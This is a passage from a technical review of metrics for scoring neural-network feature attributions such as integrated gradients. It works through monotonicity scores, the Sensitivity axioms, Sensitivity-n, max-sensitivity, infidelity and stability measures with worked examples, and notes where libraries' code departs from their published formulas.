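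An attribution can fail the check when adding a feature to those already in place lowers the output. Take h(a, b) = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b − 0.4ab at the input (1, 1), with 0 as both reference and replacement. IG gives (0.3, 0.1), so the program adds b first, and the output rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 0.5. If the two numbers were swapped, the program would add a first. The output would then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and fall to 0.5, and the attribution would rightly fail the check.

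Arya and colleagues expect the probability to rise if the features are independent and positively correlated with the decision. But if each feature raises the probability regardless of the others, any order passes the check, so it tests only whether the features marked as positive raise the output, not whether they are ranked correctly.

According to AIX360's documentation, its monotonicity function returns only true or false, so a dip of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. The Python library trustML, which builds on AIX360, averages the results over a dataset to give a pass rate. This rate depends heavily on the number of features. If every step had an independent 1% chance of a dip, 82% of inputs with 20 steps would pass, but only 37% of those with 100 steps.

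### Correlating attributions with effects

Nguyen and Martínez proposed a different score in 2020, the rank correlation between the features' absolute attributions and their estimated effects. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A simplified version measures a feature's effect as the fall in the output when only that feature is removed. Tied features each get the average of their ranks.

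| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG attribution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rank | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Fall when removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between the two rows of ranks is 0.33. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1), which are exactly the effects of removing each feature alone, so it scores 1. The score is therefore higher for the attribution that assigns the redundant pair zero importance.

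Liu and colleagues call a very similar score "faithfulness". It is the linear (Pearson) correlation between the attributions and the absolute effects of removing single features, and IG gets 0.58. Their formula keeps the signs of the attributions, so it can give correct attributions a low score. If three features contribute 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 to an additive model, the exact attributions score −0.72, because the feature with the largest effect has the most negative attribution. Taking absolute attributions, as Nguyen and Martínez do, raises the score to 1. AIX360's own faithfulness score avoids the problem by correlating the signed attributions with the output that remains after each removal and reversing the sign of the result.

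### Comparing neighbouring features

XAI-Bench is the library that Liu and colleagues released with their artificial datasets. Its monotonicity score starts with no features kept and adds them one at a time, with the most important first. Let δi be the change in the expected output when the program adds the next feature after the top i. The published formula for D features is

monotonicity = (1/(D − 1)) · Σi=0..D−2 I(|δi| ≤ |δi+1|)

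Here I(·) is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the second feature has at least as large an effect as the first. The inequality is the wrong way round, because the most important features come first and effects should shrink down the list. The text of the paper describes the score correctly, as the share of features whose effect is greater than that of the next one.

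The error is visible in an additive model whose features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Exact attributions rank the features in that order, so each feature added has a smaller effect than the one before. These attributions score 1 by the description but 0 by the formula. The formula gives a score of 1 to the reverse ranking, which is the worst possible.

On the example network, with removed features set to 0, IG's order is x3, x1, x2, x4.

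| Comparison | Effects | Right by the description | Right by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 with x1 | 0.3, 0.4 | no | yes |
| x1 with x2 | 0.4, 0 | yes | no |
| x2 with x4 | 0, 0.1 | no | yes |
| Score | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The inequality would make sense if the program added the least important features first. That order gives the same score as the description for additive models, but not for models with interactions. On the example network, the effects would be 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0.3, and IG would score 2/3 instead of 1/3.

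### What the programs compute

Sithakoul and colleagues reprint the inequality in their paper on BEExAI, the library for tabular data, and explain that a score of 1 means each feature brings a larger improvement than a less important one. BEExAI's source code matches this explanation, not the formula. It adds the most important features first, but records the gap between the current output and the full prediction. The gap shrinks as the output improves, so a larger improvement is a more negative change. The same inequality, applied to these changes, gives a higher score when the improvements get smaller as features are added. The code comment that the least important features come first is incorrect.

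The code has two other peculiarities. Its list of gaps begins with the output for the replacement values instead of the gap at that point. Suppose f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.1c and all three features equal 1. The gaps should be 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which change by −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, so exact attributions should score 1. The code starts the list with 0.1, so the first change becomes +0.3, the first comparison fails and the score drops to 1/2. On the example network, IG scores 1/3 with or without this error.

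The code also averages the gaps over all inputs before comparing them, which can hide errors. If the second and third features added raise the output by 0.3 and 0.1 on one input, and by 0.1 and 0.2 on another, the averages are 0.2 and 0.15. The comparison then counts as fully correct, although the order is wrong on one of the two inputs. The published scores on the diamonds dataset, with nine features and five random seeds, are consistent with this procedure because they are all multiples of 1/40, as eight comparisons in each of five runs would produce.

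Published descriptions of XAI-Bench's monotonicity score conflict. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), who extended the library with their own methods in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, describe the score with the inequality reversed. They also say that it measures each feature's effect by including or excluding that feature alone, while the formula of Liu and colleagues adds features cumulatively. Under their description, IG scores 1/3 on the example network if ties count as wrong and 2/3 if they count as right. Checking the code is the only way to tell which version produced a given score. The *XAI-Bench* repository has no numbered releases, so anyone who quotes a score from it should also record the exact state of the code.

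The scores that Liu and colleagues report are weak evidence that the metric rewards shrinking effects. They tested up to six methods and a random baseline on three artificial datasets. Random weights scored between 0.525 and 0.537, while the best method on each dataset scored between 0.551 and 0.598. The best method on the first dataset was breakDown, which greedily picks the features with the largest effect on the output. Liu and colleagues say that this makes it well suited to the metric, which would be true only if shrinking effects earned a high score. Random scores slightly above one half are also consistent with this, because correlated features leave less for later ones to add. However, breakDown had the lowest score of all, 0.493, on the dataset that imitates wine quality.

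Whichever version the program used, the metric barely distinguished the methods from random weights. On the first dataset, SHAP scored 0.537 and random weights scored 0.525, although SHAP's attributions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true Shapley values. BreakDown's correlation with them was −0.127. The sorting may be the reason. If an additive model has the contributions 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5 and the program sorts them by signed value, the absolute effects shrink from 0.4 to 0.1, then grow to 0.2 and 0.5. With many features of both signs, exact attributions would score close to one half whichever direction the program sorted them.

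### Comparing signs only

*xai_evals* (2025) is a software package that generates and scores explanations. Its monotonicity formula is the share of neighbouring attributions that have the same sign. This can be computed from the attributions alone, without running the network, although the accompanying text describes a score that follows the model's output.

IG's attributions for the example network are all positive, so they score 1, as would any four positive numbers. A correct attribution for a model whose features have both positive and negative effects scores less than 1. If neighbours are adjacent columns in the table, the score also depends on the order of the columns. For example, (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.1) scores 0, but the same numbers reordered as (0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) score 2/3. The formula as printed therefore isn't a test of faithfulness. The package's code may differ from the printed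 formula, as BEExAI's code differs from its paper.

Such differences are common enough that the *User guidelines* for Quantus, a large library of explanation metrics, warn that its implementations may differ from the original ones and haven't been verified by the original authors. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that gives only the word "monotonicity" and a number.

### The formulas side by side

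The table compares IG with three other attributions on the example network. One swaps IG's scores for x3 and x4, and another gives x1 all the credit for the redundant pair. In the last column, zero counts as a third sign, alongside positive and negative.

| Attribution | AIX360 check | Rank correlation | Neighbouring effects, as described | Neighbouring effects, as printed | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
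| IG, (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | pass | 0.33 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| x3 and x4 swapped, (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | pass | −0.33 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | pass | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All credit to x1, (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | pass | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Swapping x3 and x4 is clearly a mistake, since the network adds their contributions of 0.3 and 0.1. Only the rank correlation detects it. The score for neighbouring effects misses it because that score depends on which features are adjacent, and the redundant pair is between x3 and x4 in both cases.

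Scored by the description, IG also does worse than a random order, which averages 0.58 over all 24 orders. The attribution that puts all the credit on x1 gets a perfect 1, for the same reason that it got the best possible sufficiency score.

### Interactions, negative contributions and cost

On the example network, neither single removals nor cumulative addition yields IG's equal shares of 0.2 for the redundant pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that each of these scores measures a feature's effect against a single set of other features, which can be unreliable for highly nonlinear models. They recommend single removals for finding which feature would change the output by itself, and cumulative addition for correlated features or for measuring features' joint effect.

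If the tester knows which features are redundant, grouping them solves the problem. Treated as one feature, the pair has an attribution of 0.4 and an effect of 0.4, ahead of x3 with 0.3 and x4 with 0.1. IG then gets a rank correlation of 1. It also gets a perfect score on neighbouring effects if the score is computed as described, but 0 if it is computed with the printed formula. In a real network, however, nobody has a list of the redundant groups, and finding them requires removing features jointly.

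Exact attributions can fail the AIX360 check if it includes features with negative contributions. For example, when all three features equal 1 in the additive model 0.6 + 0.3a − 0.1b − 0.2c, adding them from the lowest attribution to the highest gives outputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, which fails because the output falls at the second step. Sorting by absolute value gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which also fails. Arya and colleagues avoid this by adding only features with positive relevance, a restriction that AIX360's documentation doesn't mention. But this leaves negative attributions untested and makes the check easy to pass for an attribution with few positive values. The useless list (0.8, 0, 0, 0), for instance, is tested on only one step, from 0.1 to 0.5.

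For regression, BEExAI uses the absolute gap between the current output and the full prediction, which can give a misleading score when features have opposite contributions. In the earlier price model, 100 + 50a − 60b, the full prediction is 90 and the gap without either feature is 10. Adding b widens the gap to 50, and then adding a closes it, so b seems to make the prediction worse even though it has the larger effect. Sorting the features by absolute attribution and comparing the absolute size of each step, |δi|, is safer. The steps here are 60 and 50, which is the right order.

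All of these scores take little computation. With fixed replacement values, they need about one run of the model per feature, and with K random draws about K runs per feature, so 100 features and 50 draws take roughly 5,000 runs for one input. Liu and colleagues contrast this with ROAR and exact Shapley values, which take much more computation. Grouping an image's pixels into patches reduces the number of runs, and it is also needed because single pixels have such small effects that comparing pixels next to each other in the ranking would mostly measure noise.

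### Monotonicity as an axiom

In game theory, monotonicity is a property of the rule for dividing a payoff. If a player's contribution to every possible group stays the same or increases, that player's share must not fall. The SHAP literature calls the corresponding requirement consistency. In the form that Geada and colleagues give, a feature i must satisfy

ai(f′, x) ≥ ai(f, x) whenever f′(z) − f′(z without i) ≥ f(z) − f(z without i)

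for every set z of kept features. The axiom compares the attributions for two models, f and f′. It is something to prove about a method, not a number to measure on a dataset, and a method that satisfies it can still get a low monotonicity score.

Gradient times input violates consistency even with one feature. Let f = x and f′ = 2·min(x, 0.9), with a reference of 0 and an input of 1. The feature's effect is 1 in f and 1.8 in f′, but its attribution falls from 1 to 0 because f′ is flat at the input.

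IG violates consistency too. The functions min(x1, x2) and x1·x2/3 both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 when either feature is 0. Adding a feature to any set therefore changes both functions by the same amount, so consistency requires identical attributions for the two. IG gives (0, 1) for the first and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, because the functions differ along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) for both. This counts against IG if an attribution should reflect only the effects of removing whole features, but not if it should also reflect the model's behavior at intermediate values.

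### Attributions for monotonic models

Chen uses the word in yet another sense and starts from models that are themselves monotonic, such as a credit model in which the predicted risk of default never falls when the number of overdue payments rises. The attributions should then be consistent with that knowledge. Chen distinguishes a weaker and a stronger requirement:

- Average individual monotonicity: if the model rises with a feature and no feature is below its reference value, the feature's attribution must not be negative.
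- Demand individual monotonicity: if only that feature's value increases, its attribution must not fall.

IG always meets the weaker requirement, since it multiplies a non-negative average slope by a non-negative difference, but it doesn't always meet the stronger one. Chen's counterexample is f = x1·x2/(x1 + x2), with reference (0, 0), for which IG gives x1 the attribution x1·x2²/(x1 + x2)². When x1 rises from 1 to 3 and x2 stays at 1, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the attribution of x1 falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. It falls because the slope with respect to x1 is lower along the line from the reference to the new input. Shapley values with a fixed reference meet both requirements, and in this example the value for x1 rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

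Chen argues that the stronger requirement isn't always necessary. To explain how one more overdue payment changed a customer's risk, the lender can use the customer's previous record as the reference input. IG then attributes the change to the extra payment, and the value it assigns can't be negative.

IG has an advantage when features have an order of severity. For example, a payment more than two months late should count for at least as much as one that is between one and two months late. Chen proves that if the model always follows this order, IG's attributions per unit of each feature also follow it on average, while Shapley values may not. The function min(0.2x1 + 0.1x2, 0.3), which Chen uses in another example, can illustrate the difference. Let x1 be the number of very late payments and x2 the number of less late ones. For a customer with ten very late payments and one less late one,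 the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.05), or 0.025 for each very late payment and 0.05 for the less late one. IG gives about 0.029 and 0.014 per payment. Chen therefore recommends Shapley values when only the effect of raising each feature individually matters, and IG when one feature must always count as more serious than another in the model.

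## Scoring sensitivity

Like consistency, the Sensitivity axiom is a property to prove about a method, while Sensitivity-n and max-sensitivity are numbers computed for a particular network and input. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists Sensitivity-n as a measure of faithfulness and low sensitivity to small input changes as a measure of stability.

### The Sensitivity axiom

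Sundararajan and colleagues split the axiom into two parts:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the reference input differ in exactly one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity(b), also known as the dummy axiom: a feature that the function doesn't depend on must get zero.

Plain gradients fail part (a) because of saturation, where the output stops changing once a feature is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at the reference x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, so the slope at the input x = 2 is 0. Gradients fail in the same way on the example network at (2, 0, 1, 1) with reference (0, 0, 1, 1). Only x1 differs and the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the slope for x1 is 0.

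Part (a) applies only when the input and reference differ in one feature. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero reference, all four features differ, so the gradient's zeros for x1 and x2 don't formally break the axiom. Sarpong and Commey point out that completeness implies part (a) only under this restriction, because the single changed feature then has to account for the whole change in output. They also cite raw gradients as a method that satisfies part (a) without completeness, but the counterexample above rules that out.

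IG passes both parts. Completeness gives it part (a), and for a feature that the function ignores, every slope along the line is 0.

DeepLIFT passes part (a) wherever it satisfies completeness, but using ordinary slopes for products can break completeness. For example, x·(2 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from its reference value of 0 to 1, but the two factors contribute slopes of 1 and −1 at x = 1, so x gets an attribution of 0.

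DeepLIFT also fails part (b), even on ordinary ReLU networks. The networks F and G from the section on computing attributions give the same output for every input, so a network that computes F − G always outputs 0. At (3, 1), DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for F and (2, −1) for G. It therefore gives (−0.5, 0.5) for F − G, although the output depends on neither feature.

GradientSHAP always passes part (b), because every gradient it samples is 0 for an irrelevant feature. With a single reference and no noise, it converges to IG, so it passes part (a) in the limit. With only five samples, it may fail. On 1 − ReLU(1 − x), all five land on the flat half of the line in 1 run out of 32, and the attribution is 0. Contributions from different references can also cancel. For f(x) = x at x = 1, the references 0 and 2 give contributions of 1 and −1, which average to 0. The axiom assumes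 one reference and doesn't forbid this, but a zero from GradientSHAP doesn't prove that a feature has no effect.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) do not accept part (a). In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, they defend plain gradients for differentiable models with continuous inputs. They call an attribution locally faithful if it predicts the output after a small input change with an error that shrinks faster than the change, and they prove that only the gradient meets this definition. One of their examples is a classifier that applies the logistic function to x², so its output is lowest at x = 0, where the slope is 0. With reference −1, part (a) requires a non-zero attribution at this point, and IG gives −0.23, which suggests that x lowers the output even though any step away from 0 raises it.

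Both numbers are correct, since the gradient is a local attribution and IG is a global one. Potyka and colleagues also compared attributions with the weights of logistic regression models on three datasets. The rank correlation was 1 for gradients, at least 0.976 for LIME and between −0.073 and 0.272 for SHAP. The low correlation is weak evidence against SHAP. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so ranking features by SHAP value need not give the order of their weights.

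### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues began with a handwritten zero on which two methods disagreed. IG gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, did not. When the researchers removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first. After about 20 pixels, IG's ranking had the larger effect, because the middle pixels mattered a lot only when many were removed together.

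To test this systematically, they defined Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every subset S of n features,

Σi∈S ai = f(x) − f(x with S removed)

Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness when n equals the number of features. When n = 1, it requires each attribution to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is true of occlusion by construction. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they study, including IG and DeepLIFT, satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. No set of attributions can do so for the example network, because x1 and x2 must both get 0 for n = 1 but must add up to 0.4 for n = 2.

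Since exact equality is out of reach, a program measures how close a method comes:

1. Draw random subsets of n features. Ancona and colleagues drew 100 for each input and each n.
2. For each subset, add up the attributions and record the change in output when the features are set to zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the changes.
4. Average over many inputs, about 1,000 per dataset in the original experiments, and repeat for other values of n.

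The experiments varied n from one feature to about 80% of the features, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the Inception V3 network on ImageNet, and film reviews. Occlusion did best for small n, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. IG and DeepLIFT captured the joint effects of many features better. Their curves were nearly identical except on the LSTM for film reviews. A very shallow network for the same reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods had correlations close to 1 on it for nearly every n.

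The example network is small enough to use every subset instead of a random sample.

| Attribution | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| All credit to x1, (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| x3 and x4 swapped, (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Gradient times input scores higher than the other method at n = 1 but lower at n = 2 and n = 3, as it did with the handwritten zero. Its score is negative at n = 3 because it gives the lowest sums to the two subsets that contain both x1 and x2. For the subset x1, x2 and x4, it predicts a fall of 0.1, but the actual fall is 0.5. Which method scores higher therefore depends on n, so a fair report shows the whole Sensitivity-n curve.

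The swap of x3 and x4 gets a negative score at every n, whereas most of the monotonicity scores did not detect it. IG also scores higher than the attribution that gives x1 all the credit, which had scored higher on sufficiency and on neighbouring effects. Because the score is an average over many subsets, it does not depend on any single removal order.

However, some errors do not affect a correlation. Multiplying every attribution by 10 leaves the score unchanged, and so does adding a constant to each, because every sum of n attributions then shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 0.25 from IG's attributions gives (−0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15), which has the same scores as IG but marks three of the four features as lowering the output. Ancona and colleagues took correlations close to 1 as a sign that the methods report negative evidence correctly. That inference is sound only for methods that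 also satisfy completeness, which fixes the constant, so a completeness check is worth running alongside Sensitivity-n.

The usual problems with replacement values apply too. The experiments set removed features to zero, which is also a common reference for IG and DeepLIFT.

### Max-sensitivity

Max-sensitivity doesn't compare an attribution with the output at all. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the attribution within a radius r of the input. Writing a(x) for the whole list of attributions at x,

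max-sensitivity = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The bars around a(y) − a(x) denote its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Yeh and colleagues measured the distance between inputs as the largest change in any one feature and set r = 0.1, so every pixel could change by up to 0.1. They estimated the maximum from 50 random points and averaged the result over 50 images. Before comparing attributions, they scaled each one to length 1, because a method with larger numbers would otherwise look less stable. On this scale, 0 means no change, 1.41 means the two attributions are at right angles, and 2 means every sign has flipped.

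The sampled maximum can underestimate the true maximum but never exceed it, since 50 points may miss the worst one. Each of the 50 points needs its own attribution, so IG with 50 steps takes about 2,500 gradient computations per image. A radius of 0.1 may allow only invisible changes in a pixel but large ones in a column of ratios, so the features of a table need a common scale first.

Several other measures share max-sensitivity's name or purpose. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) mentions average-sensitivity as an alternative to the maximum. *xai_evals* uses "sensitivity" for the mean absolute change in the attributions after adding a little noise. Local stability, also called the Lipschitz measure, divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input. It can be infinite for gradients of ReLU networks. In the example network,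 the slope for x1 drops from 0.4 to 0 as x1 + x2 passes 1, and two inputs on either side can be arbitrarily close together. Max-sensitivity stays finite in such cases, which is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer it.

For IG on the example network, suppose x1 moves from 1 to 1.1. The sum x1 + x2 then reaches 1 at α = 1/2.1 ≈ 0.476 on the line from the reference, instead of at 0.5. The attribution of x1 rises to 1.1 · 0.4 · 0.476 = 0.2095 and that of x2 falls to 0.1905. The length of the change is about 0.013. The plain gradient and gradient times input don't change.

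If we let all four features move by up to 0.1 and scale each attribution to length 1, max-sensitivity is 0.093 for IG, 0.065 for gradient times input and 0 for the plain gradient. The plain gradient and gradient times input, which leave out x1 and x2, look more stable than IG, which includes them.

### Stability without faithfulness

A low max-sensitivity is not evidence of faithfulness. As Yeh and colleagues acknowledge, an attribution method that returns the same scores for every input gets a perfect 0 without using the network at all.

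A faithful attribution also has to change where the model's output does. If x3 rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of the example network rises by 0.03, and IG's attribution for x3 rises from 0.30 to 0.33, as it should. Completeness sets a minimum for such changes. If the output changes by Δ while the reference stays fixed, the attributions must change by Δ in total, and with n features the length of that change is at least |Δ|/√n. Any method that satisfies completeness therefore has nonzero max-sensitivity, before scaling, unless the output is constant around the input.

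Potyka and colleagues draw the same conclusion for models that react abruptly to a changed word or pixel. An explanation of what the model does should reflect these abrupt changes, so they would require stable attributions only where the model is stable. Subhash and colleagues raise a related objection, that enforcing local stability strictly makes explanations insensitive to all small changes, including those that alter the prediction.

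Other papers treat stability as part of faithfulness. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) requires a faithful method to give similar explanations for similar inputs, among other criteria, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This view has some merit. When x1 goes from 1 to 1.1, the output and all nearby slopes stay the same, but IG shifts credit from x2 to x1 because of the path to the reference. Someone could reasonably call this shift unwanted.

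A theorem by Yeh and colleagues supports a limited version of this view. It uses infidelity, the mean squared error when an attribution predicts how the output responds to large changes in the input. Let A be the largest average change in those predictions within the radius, and let B and B′ be the largest changes in the model's output around the original input and around the altered ones. If A is greater than B + B′, then somewhere within the radius the infidelity is at least

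((A − B − B′)/2)²

An attribution that varies much more than the model does across nearby inputs must be wrong for at least one of them. High instability can therefore count against a method, but low instability can't count in its favour, because a stable attribution can also be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The paper uses "stable" to mean that independent evaluations agree, so the result has little bearing on sensitivity to small changes in one input. Averaging over many evaluations restores this kind of stability but creates ties between interchangeable features.

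### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' answer to the problem of the constant attribution is to measure infidelity alongside max-sensitivity, and to accept greater stability only if infidelity doesn't rise. Let I be the list of amounts subtracted from the features. For an attribution φ made of slopes,

infidelity = E[(Σi Ii·φi − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

For attributions such as IG's, which are already multiplied by the feature's difference from the reference, the sum on the left is the total attribution of the removed features. A catalogue of metrics from the German research centre DFKI groups infidelity with Sensitivity-n and completeness. The main difference is that infidelity uses squared error instead of correlation, so in principle an attribution with the wrong scale gets a worse score. In their experiments, however, Yeh and colleagues first rescaled each attribution for the best fit, so having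 the right total did not improve a method's score.

Setting each feature to 0 with probability one half on the example network gives an infidelity of 0.02 for IG and 0.04 for gradient times input. Gradient times input is off by 0.4 when both x1 and x2 are set to 0, and is exact otherwise. IG is off by 0.2 whenever exactly one of them is set to 0.

IG doesn't have the lowest possible infidelity here. The attribution (0.16, 0.16, 0.26, 0.06) reaches 0.012, although the network plainly adds 0.3 for x3 and 0.1 for x4. It understates them to offset its errors on the pair. Different probabilities for the subsets would give a different winner. Yeh and colleagues prove that several known methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of I:

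| Change made to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient |
| Removal of one feature at a time | Occlusion |
| Removal of all features at once | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |
| Removal of random subsets with SHAP's weights | Shapley values |

With SHAP's weights, IG would have the lowest infidelity on the example network, because its attributions equal the Shapley values there. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the researchers state how they changed the input.

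A small study with people gives infidelity some independent support as a measure. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, and 16 people guessed from the explanations which of the two the network had used. They were right 88% of the time with an explanation optimised for low infidelity (infidelity 0), 53% with IG (0.35) and 47% with plain gradients (0.55). Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The optimised explanation had an advantage, though, because the changes used to compute it removed exactly the half of the image that held the picture or the caption.

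### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces an attribution with its average over many slightly altered copies of the input. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over copies with random noise. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed attribution is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original attribution around the input.

More surprisingly, they claim that smoothing can also reduce infidelity. They illustrate this with a continuous function of a and b that rises in steps and always stays within 0.5 of their average. On some steps only a raises the output, and on others only b does. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), as if b had no effect. Raising b to 12.1 changes the gradient to (0, 1), and raising it to 15.9 increases the output to 18. The gradient is therefore unstable and a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Averaged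 over a wide area, it becomes about (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and predicts those effects better.

The general theorem gives an upper limit for the infidelity of the smoothed attribution:

C2/(1 − 2√C1) times the average infidelity around the input

C1 is small if the model's response varies little between neighbouring inputs compared with the attribution's errors. C2 is at most 1, and it is small if the errors at neighbouring inputs have opposite signs and cancel. As printed, the theorem allows C1 up to 0.71, but it makes sense only for C1 below 0.25, because above that the limit on the squared error is negative. Even then, it guarantees an improvement only if the fraction is less than 1, which a user can check only by measuring C1 and C2.

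The experiments used 200 altered copies of each image, with each pixel changed by up to 0.2. The table gives max-sensitivity first and infidelity second, and lower is better for both. "Optimised" is the attribution that minimises infidelity when random squares are removed from the image, and the test also altered images by removing random squares.

| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
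| Gradient times input | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| IG | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Optimised | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

Smoothing never made either score worse, so stability and faithfulness need not conflict. But it improved IG's stability much more than its infidelity, which improved by less than 1% on CIFAR-10. The averages cover only 50 images and have no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be noise. On ImageNet, the attribution with by far the lowest infidelity was also the least stable, as measured by max-sensitivity.

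Too much smoothing can make an attribution less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. An attribution averaged over a very wide area reflects the particular input less.

They also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It lowered IG's max-sensitivity on MNIST from 2.05 to 0.16 and its infidelity from 1.78 to 0.21. Attributions of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the 2.05 must come from a different scaling. The lower scores are for a different network that reacts more smoothly, so they may be a reason to train networks this way, but they don't help explain a network already in use.

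### Judging stability by the model's output

More recent proposals try to separate the instability of an attribution from that of the network. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced relative stability, which measures the change in an attribution relative to the change in the input, the network's internal representation or its output. The output-based version needs a rule for cases where the output doesn't change, as when x1 goes from 1 to 1.1, because a plain ratio would divide by zero.

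In December 2025, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, proposed to compare attributions only between inputs that the network itself treats as similar. They call the score Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR). An input y counts as similar to x if it lies within a distance ρ and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ. OSR is the average change in the attribution over such inputs:

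OSR = E‖a(x) − a(y)‖

Lower sensitivity is better. One objection to using random noise to measure it is that the noise often changes the prediction. In one test, uniform noise of up to 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. When the prediction changes, the change in the attributions partly reflects the network's fragility.

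One way to find similar inputs is to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. This method trains a new pair for each image, using about 1,500 copies of it, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They then scored attribution methods on pairs of networks, one well trained and one stopped after an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. By a conventional sensitivity score, based on nearby training images, integrated gradients (IG) was the least stable method on the well-trained network but the fourth most stable on the undertrained one. For each of the three datasets, OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

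This consistency suggests that OSR depends less on how well the network was trained. But OSR still doesn't test faithfulness, because a constant attribution gets a perfect 0. Similar outputs can also have different causes. The example network gives 0.9 for both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0.9, 1.3), but the contributions of x3 and x4 change to 0.27 and 0.13 for the second input, so a faithful attribution has to change too.

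The similarity requirement was also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5, and if one logit falls by 5 while the others stay the same, the odds of that class shrink by a factor of about 148. The printed training objective penalises images whose logit has fallen by less than δ, which pushes them away from the original output, although the definition requires them to stay close to it.

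Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while IG was among the less stable methods and had higher fidelity. They ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Yeh and colleagues had found that moderate smoothing improved both, but the two studies used different networks, smoothing settings and measures. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity with Sensitivity-n at a single n for each dataset, for example 392 of the 784 pixels on MNIST. Since the best method can change with n, their ranking may not hold for smaller or larger groups of pixels.

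## Checking the scores and reporting a comparison

Metrics need testing too, because two of them can give conflicting rankings of the same explanations. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's prediction for a one-line film review. Sufficiency ranked the method that removes single words first and LIME last. The share of words that must be removed before the predicted class changes ranked LIME first and single-word removal last.

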